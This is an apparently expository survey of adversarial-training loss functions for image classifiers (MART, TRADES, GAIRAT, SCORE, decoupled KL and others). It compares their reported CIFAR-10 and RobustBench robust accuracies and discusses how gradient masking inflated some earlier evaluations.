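Adversarial training perturbs every training image, including those the network already gets wrong. Wang and colleagues asked whether these images matter in the same way as the rest. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and found that it misclassified 13% of its training images without any attack. They then picked an equal number of correctly classified images and retrained the network several times, treating one of the two groups differently each time.

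Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect. A weaker, single-step attack worked nearly as well as ten-step PGD on the misclassified images, but using it on the correctly classified ones reduced robust accuracy somewhat. Adding a KL pairing term helped for both groups, but more for the misclassified one. Wang and colleagues concluded that for misclassified images, the loss matters more than the strength of the attack. However, misclassified images are also harder, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of misclassification from the effect of difficulty.

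To turn this into a loss, they began by counting mistakes. Let $h$ be the predicted label and $x'$ the attacked image. Each image contributes

$$\mathbf 1[h(x')\neq y]+\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq h(x')]\cdot\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is the usual robust error. The product adds a further penalty when the network gets the clean image wrong and the attack changes its answer. For a correctly classified image, a changed answer is already a robust error, so Wang and colleagues saw no need to count it again.

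Each bracket then needs a smooth substitute. The changed answer becomes a KL divergence, as in TRADES. The condition that the clean image is misclassified becomes $1-p_y(x)$, which is near 1 when the network gives the correct class little probability and near 0 when it is confidently right. For the robust error, Wang and colleagues used a "boosted" cross-entropy (BCE), which adds a penalty on the most likely wrong class:

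$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)=-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big).$$

They reasoned that attacked images need a stronger classifier than clean ones, and that the extra term would widen its margin. The full MART loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

The training attack is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. The table shows the calculation at $\lambda = 5$ for two images whose true class is the first.

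| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Attacked logits | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Weight, $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Weighted pairing term | 0.70 | 1.01 |

The attack changes the misclassified image's probabilities less, but MART penalises that change more. With the same $\lambda$, the TRADES pairing term would be 2.10 for the first image and 1.33 for the second.

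Because the KL divergence does not depend on the true label, only the boosted cross-entropy directly trains the network to predict the right class on attacked images. The weight on the KL divergence also contributes to learning, because the network can lower the loss by giving the correct class more probability on the clean image, which shrinks the weight. MART has no separate classification term for clean images.

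### The reported gains

In tests on ResNet-18, removing the KL term, the weight or both clearly reduced robust accuracy. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also gave substantially worse results, so part of MART's measured gain does not come from singling out misclassified images. Applying the boosted loss to clean images caused severe overfitting late in training. Making the attack maximise the KL divergence, as TRADES does, did not help.

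The main comparisons on CIFAR-10 used 20-step PGD and CW, a version of PGD that maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the correct-class logit. For WideResNet-34-10, the table gives results for both attacks at the best epoch and for PGD at the last epoch.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, CW | WideResNet, PGD, best | WideResNet, PGD, last | WideResNet, CW, best |
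|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 47.55% | 45.98% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 50.25% | 48.29% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% |
| MART | 55.57% | 54.87% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% |

MART and TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy, about 83% on ResNet-18 and 84% on WideResNet. MART's robust accuracy was more than five points higher on ResNet-18, but only about two points higher on WideResNet at each method's best epoch. The WideResNet gap was four points at the last epoch because MART had overfitted less.

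### Stronger attacks reverse the order

Wang and colleagues also combined MART with robust self-training (RST), which Carmon and colleagues introduced in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). RST trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust network on both sets with the TRADES loss. With 500,000 extra images and a 28-layer WideResNet, replacing the TRADES loss with MART raised accuracy under PGD from 63.10% to 65.04%.

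RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for the released RST network and 56.29% for the MART one, so MART trails by 3.2 points instead of leading by 1.9. However, MART's published and RobustBench figures may describe different networks. The model that Wang and colleagues released, trained with the 500,000 images, has a clean accuracy of 87.50% on RobustBench, while their paper reports 86.30%. RST's two clean accuracy figures match to within 0.01 points. Some of MART's 8.7-point drop in robust accuracy may therefore come from a different training run or checkpoint.

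The extra images helped much more than either change to the loss. RST scores 6.5 points higher than TRADES under AutoAttack, even though it uses a shallower network.

The order also reverses without extra data. Ma and colleagues tested a MART network with the same clean accuracy, 83.62%, as the WideResNet-34-10 that Wang and colleagues released. The table compares the MART network with TRADES and early-stopped adversarial training.

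| Attack | Early stopping | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.80% | 54.98% | 55.84% |
| CW | 55.80% | 55.07% | 56.09% |
| PGD on the margin, one wrong class at a time | 52.42% | 52.61% | 51.00% |
| AutoAttack | 52.34% | 52.54% | 50.94% |

MART is narrowly the best of the three under the first two attacks and clearly the worst under the others. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reported a similar switch in ranking for the released networks, with MART about a point ahead of TRADES under one attack and about a point behind under another. MART remains well above Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, but on this evidence its loss gives no improvement over plain adversarial training stopped at the right time.

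### What the checks for gradient masking missed

Wang and colleagues checked for the usual symptoms of gradient masking and found none. Twenty steps of PGD succeeded more often than a single step, and white-box attacks succeeded more often than perturbations made on a separate network. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did no better than PGD.

These checks compare PGD with attacks that are normally weaker, so they detect PGD's failures only when they are large enough for a weaker attack to do better. On ResNet-18, MART's accuracy was 82.70% against perturbations from a separate network and 55.57% against white-box PGD. PGD could have missed many more adversarial examples and still been the stronger attack. Ma and colleagues ran a longer list of such checks on four other defences and found no clear sign of masking. However, the accuracy of one of the four, adversarial interpolation training, fell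 from 73.05% under PGD to 36.46% under AutoAttack.

They attribute such cases to imbalanced gradients. An attack on the margin is meant to raise the strongest wrong logit and lower the correct one at the same time. At some pixels these require opposite changes, and the larger gradient determines which change the attack makes. If the gradient for lowering the correct logit dominates, the attack can end up where that logit is low but every wrong logit is even lower, while an adversarial example lies in the other direction. Attacks that use cross-entropy have the same weakness.

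Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack works around this by optimizing only one of the two logits for the first 20 steps, alternating between them across restarts, and then the full margin for the remaining 80. MART's accuracy was 55.84% under PGD and 51.50% under this attack, a drop of 4.3 points. The drop was 2.2 points for TRADES and 2.9 for early stopping.

Imbalance is thus a plausible reason why PGD overestimated MART's robustness, but the evidence is indirect. MART's gradients were more imbalanced than those of two defences that Ma and colleagues classed as susceptible, yet they did not class MART as susceptible. They required accuracy to fall more than two points below its level under the best existing single untargeted attack, and MART's fell 1.4 points below.

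Ma and colleagues blamed much of the imbalance in other defences on training that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Label smoothing does this by replacing the one correct label with a softened mixture. Adding it to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack remained at about 44.6%. MART's boosted cross-entropy penalises only the most likely wrong class, which could have a similar levelling effect, though Ma and colleagues did not test that term separately.

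## Other changes to the loss and what they add in matched comparisons

Many other variants change one part of the adversarial training loss. Some give each image its own weight or margin, others replace the cross-entropy or the distance between two predictions, and one searches for worst-case network weights as well as worst-case pixels. On CIFAR-10, most of these variants change robust accuracy by less than one percentage point when the network and the data stay the same, while adding a million synthetic training images changes it by about nine points.

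### Weights and margins for individual images

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every image. *MMA Training* (2020) argues that this limit is too large for some images and too small for others. It works with each image's margin $d_i$, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, and tries to enlarge that margin up to a cap:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max(0,\, d_{\max}-d_i)\;+\;\beta\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(f(x_i),y_i).$$

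For images that the network already misclassifies, MMA training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, because there is no margin to enlarge. Its reported robust accuracy was 47.18%, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44% with AutoAttack. That is below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model, although the MMA network is much narrower.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, keeps the limit fixed and changes the weights. During the training attack, it counts the PGD steps $\kappa_i$ that an image survives before its label flips. An image that flips early probably lies near a decision boundary, so it gets more weight:

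$$\frac1n\sum_i \omega(\kappa_i)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x_i'),y_i).$$

The function $\omega$ never rises with $\kappa_i$, and the weights average 1. Images far from any boundary almost drop out of the loss.

Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, GAIRAT reportedly kept 53.76% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, seven points more than plain adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the GAIRAT network and multiplied its logits by ten inside the attack. This doesn't change any predicted label, but accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same scaling weakened the attack against the network trained with plain adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy under 20 steps remained 46.73%. GAIRAT was therefore less robust than plain adversarial training. Running PGD for 200 steps without scaling had barely lowered GAIRAT's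 accuracy, so the usual check of adding steps did not reveal the problem.

Hitaj and colleagues blame subtle gradient masking caused by the reweighted loss. A plausible mechanism follows from the cross-entropy gradient, which weights each wrong class by its probability. With logits of (0.2, 0.1, 0), the two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.30, so the attack pushes both up almost equally. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.09, so the attack concentrates on the more probable one.

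With extra images, GAIRAT scores 59.64% on RobustBench, almost the same as RST (59.53%), which has the same architecture but no reweighting.

### Replacing the cross-entropy

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) changes the classification term. Its Max-Mahalanobis centre loss assigns each class a fixed target point $\mu_k$ before training, with the points spread as far apart as possible. The network then learns to place each image's output at the target for its class:

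$$\tfrac12\,\|f(x')-\mu_y\|^2.$$

At test time, the predicted class is the one with the nearest target. Cross-entropy only rewards the correct logit for exceeding the others, while this loss also rewards tight clustering of images from the same class. Dense clusters were meant to give the network more examples to learn from around each class.

The reported robust accuracy was 55.0%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 43.48%, so the reported figure is no longer evidence that the loss is better than cross-entropy. The low score under AutoAttack doesn't show that the loss is worse, because the network is a small ResNet-32.

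### Other distances between two predictions

TRADES measures the change in a prediction with the KL divergence. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) introduces SCORE, which uses the squared distance between the probabilities instead:

$$\|p(x)-p(x')\|^2.$$

For clean logits of (2, 1, 0) and attacked logits of (1, 2, 0), this distance is 0.35 and the KL divergence is 0.42. The distance can never exceed 2, so one badly disturbed image cannot dominate a batch, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. The motivation was that the true class probabilities may change slightly as the image changes, in which case a loss that requires constant predictions creates part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

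Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept the KL divergence but separated the two jobs it does during training. Write $z$ and $z'$ for the clean and attacked logits, $p$ and $p'$ for the probabilities, and

$$d_{jk}=(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)$$

for the change in the gap between classes $j$ and $k$. They proved that KL gives the same gradients as

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\,d_{jk}^2\;-\;\sum_j p_j\log p'_j,$$

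provided that each term trains only one of the two predictions. The first term adjusts the clean logits and treats the attacked logits and the weights $p_jp_k$ as constants. The second is a cross-entropy that adjusts the attacked prediction and treats the clean probabilities as its labels. In the running example, the gap between the first two classes changes by 2 and the other two gaps change by 1. Because the first two classes also have the highest probabilities, their gap supplies about 89% of the first term.

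This split allowed them to change one part without the other. They let the first term train the attacked prediction too. They also replaced the image's own probabilities in the weights with averages over all images of the same class, because a misclassified image would otherwise put the most weight on the wrong class.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, added an exponent that evens out the weights. Raising $p_jp_k$ to the power 0.4 turns weights of 0.16 and 0.02 into 0.48 and 0.22. They tested the changes cumulatively on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes:

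| Pairing term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| First term trains both predictions | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Weights raised to the power 0.4 | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights averaged over each class | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Most of the robustness gain comes from the exponent, but the exponent also makes every weight larger, so a stronger pairing term overall could explain part of that gain. Using class averages adds little robustness but raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, a model trained with the generalised loss scores 67.75%, almost the same as the 67.73% that RobustBench lists for the earlier version.

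Logit pairing has also returned in a form that avoids one of its old weaknesses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, divide each set of logits by its length before comparing them:

$$\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\left\|\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}-\frac{f(x')}{\|f(x')\|}\right\|^2.$$

Halving all the logits shrinks the ALP penalty but leaves the normalised distance unchanged (0.4 in the running example). This distance is multiplied by the same weight that MART uses.

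Liu and colleagues combined this loss with weight interpolation. After each epoch, they replace the network's weights with a mixture of the new weights and the previous mixture. The share of the old mixture grows from about 18% after the first epoch to 95% by the end, which steadies training and limits overfitting. They also applied interpolation to older losses, including MAIL, another method that gives more weight to images near a decision boundary. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack for a 32-layer WideResNet.

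| Loss | Ordinary training | With interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.78% | 48.35% |
| ALP | 49.68% | 52.35% |
| MAIL | 47.26% | 52.22% |
| MART | 49.58% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 50.38% | 53.73% |
| Normalised logit pairing | – | 53.83% |

With interpolation, normalised pairing beats TRADES by only 0.1 points in robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy is three points higher (85.04% against 82.08%). TRADES leads plain adversarial training by more than five points. It has no such lead on CIFAR-100, where it scores 29.25%, compared with 29.47% for plain adversarial training with interpolation and 30.07% for normalised pairing.

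### Perturbing the network's weights

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* changes the min-max objective itself. It adds a second adversary, which alters the network's weights $\theta$ by a small amount $v$:

$$\min_\theta\max_{v}\;\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

In each layer, the size of $v$ is at most a small fraction of the size of the layer's weights. At each step, the trainer first attacks the images, then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient at the shifted weights. It applies the update to the original weights. Training therefore leads to weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly, and such flat regions tend to go with less overfitting.

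The second adversary works with any of the losses above. With TRADES and no extra data, it reaches 56.17% on RobustBench, about three points more than the original TRADES network.

### Matched pairs on RobustBench

The next table pairs RobustBench entries, as of April 2026, that have the same architecture and use similar amounts of data. Two of the baselines, from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), use synthetic images from diffusion models. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and differences are in percentage points.

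| Changed method | Baseline | WideResNet | Added images | Robust accuracy, changed | Robust accuracy, baseline | Difference, robust | Difference, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | RST | 28-10 | Real | 59.64% | 59.53% | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Weight perturbation | RST | 28-10 | Real | 60.04% | 59.53% | +0.51 | −1.44 |
| Weight perturbation | TRADES | 34-10 | None | 56.17% | 53.08% | +3.09 | +0.44 |
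| Decoupled KL | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.73% | 67.31% | +0.42 | −0.28 |
| SCORE | Rebuffi and colleagues | 28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 61.04% | 60.73% | +0.31 | +1.28 |
| SCORE | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 63.35% | 64.20% | −0.85 | +0.47 |

Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one network five times to judge how much of this could be chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If other networks vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17. GAIRAT's lead is well below that, and its entry also uses a slightly smaller perturbation limit.

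The Decoupled KL pair is the cleanest comparison because Cui, Zhu and colleagues followed the baseline's training configuration and replaced only the KL term. Their 67.75% is an average over three runs. The gain of about 0.4 points is therefore probably real, but it amounts to about 40 of the 10,000 test images. The gain also depends on the kind of attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for an attack that limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Under that attack, the Decoupled KL network scores 69.61%, below its baseline's 70.25%.

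SCORE and Rebuffi and colleagues differ in their training setups as well as their losses. SCORE's networks trained for 400 epochs with batches of 512 images. Rebuffi and colleagues' networks trained for 800 epochs with batches of 1,024, and also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. SCORE reaches similar robustness and higher clean accuracy with half the epochs, which counts in its favour. But it is more robust at some network sizes and less robust at others, so these pairs give no clear evidence that squared error makes a network more robust than KL.

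Weight perturbation has the largest gain, three points over TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* got about 54% from TRADES by increasing the weight decay, so tuning accounts for some of the gain and leaves about two points. With extra images, the gain is only half a point, and clean accuracy falls by more than one point. A smaller gain is expected from a method that works by limiting overfitting, because extra images also limit it.

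### Data, network size and training settings

Wang, Pang and colleagues trained all their networks with the TRADES loss, using a pairing weight of 5 on CIFAR-10. Their experiments therefore show how much robust accuracy can change while the loss function stays almost the same. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, mostly for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
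|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 million synthetic images | 54.37% | 63.35% | 8.98 |
| Using 50 million instead of 1 million | 63.35% | 64.53% | 1.18 |
| Generating the images in 20 steps instead of 5 | 57.78% | 63.35% | 5.57 |
| Training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400, with 20 million images | 63.69% | 67.31% | 3.62 |
| Using a WideResNet-70-16 | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| Using batches of 2,048 instead of 128, with 5 million images | 63.90% | 65.50% | 1.60 |
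| Smoothing the labels slightly | 62.83% | 63.35% | 0.52 |

Adding the first million images did not change the number of training steps, so the nine-point gain came from more varied data rather than longer training. Label smoothing, a one-line change to the classification target, helps as much as Decoupled KL.

The effect of training length also depends on the amount of data. Without synthetic images, training for 400 epochs instead of stopping at the best epoch lowers accuracy from 54.57% to 44.89%. With 20 million synthetic images, the last epoch is about as good as the best, and longer training keeps helping. A new loss that does well on 50,000 images because it reduces overfitting may therefore add little on 20 million.

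The leading entry on RobustBench, at 73.71%, also uses the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained this 94-layer network on 300 million synthetic images. It scores three points higher than the best network from Wang, Pang and colleagues (70.69%), which uses the same pairing loss. In the table above, no matched pair with synthetic data gains even half a point from the change in loss.

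Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and image quality. The formulas predict a plateau near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, roughly a tenth of which the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer applied. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Scaling up current methods is therefore an impractical way to close the remaining gap, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

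### Aligning the classifier with a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model for more than generating images. They added a term that compares the classifier's internal features for an attacked image, $h(x')$, with the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, $h_D(x)$:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,h_D(x)\big).$$

A small trainable network $g$ maps between the two sets of features, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. The diffusion model stays frozen during training and is not needed afterward. Unlike the pairing terms in ALP and TRADES, this term uses a second network, so the classifier cannot satisfy it just by making its outputs smaller or more uniform.

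| Dataset and network | Baseline | With alignment | Difference, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, no synthetic images | 55.27% | 57.71% | +4.56 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | +0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer, 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | +0.78 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% | +1.90 |

The two middle columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gain is again largest without synthetic images. Unlike Decoupled KL, alignment also helps against the attack that limits the perturbation's total length, raising the 20-million-image network's accuracy from 70.25% to 71.77%.

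With one million synthetic images, alignment raises robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. Training the baseline for 800 epochs instead of 400, with larger batches, raises it nearly as much, to 63.96%. Huang and colleagues also tested whether any second network would give the same benefit by replacing the diffusion model with a network of the same design that they had trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the baseline without alignment, so the benefit depends on what the diffusion model has learned.
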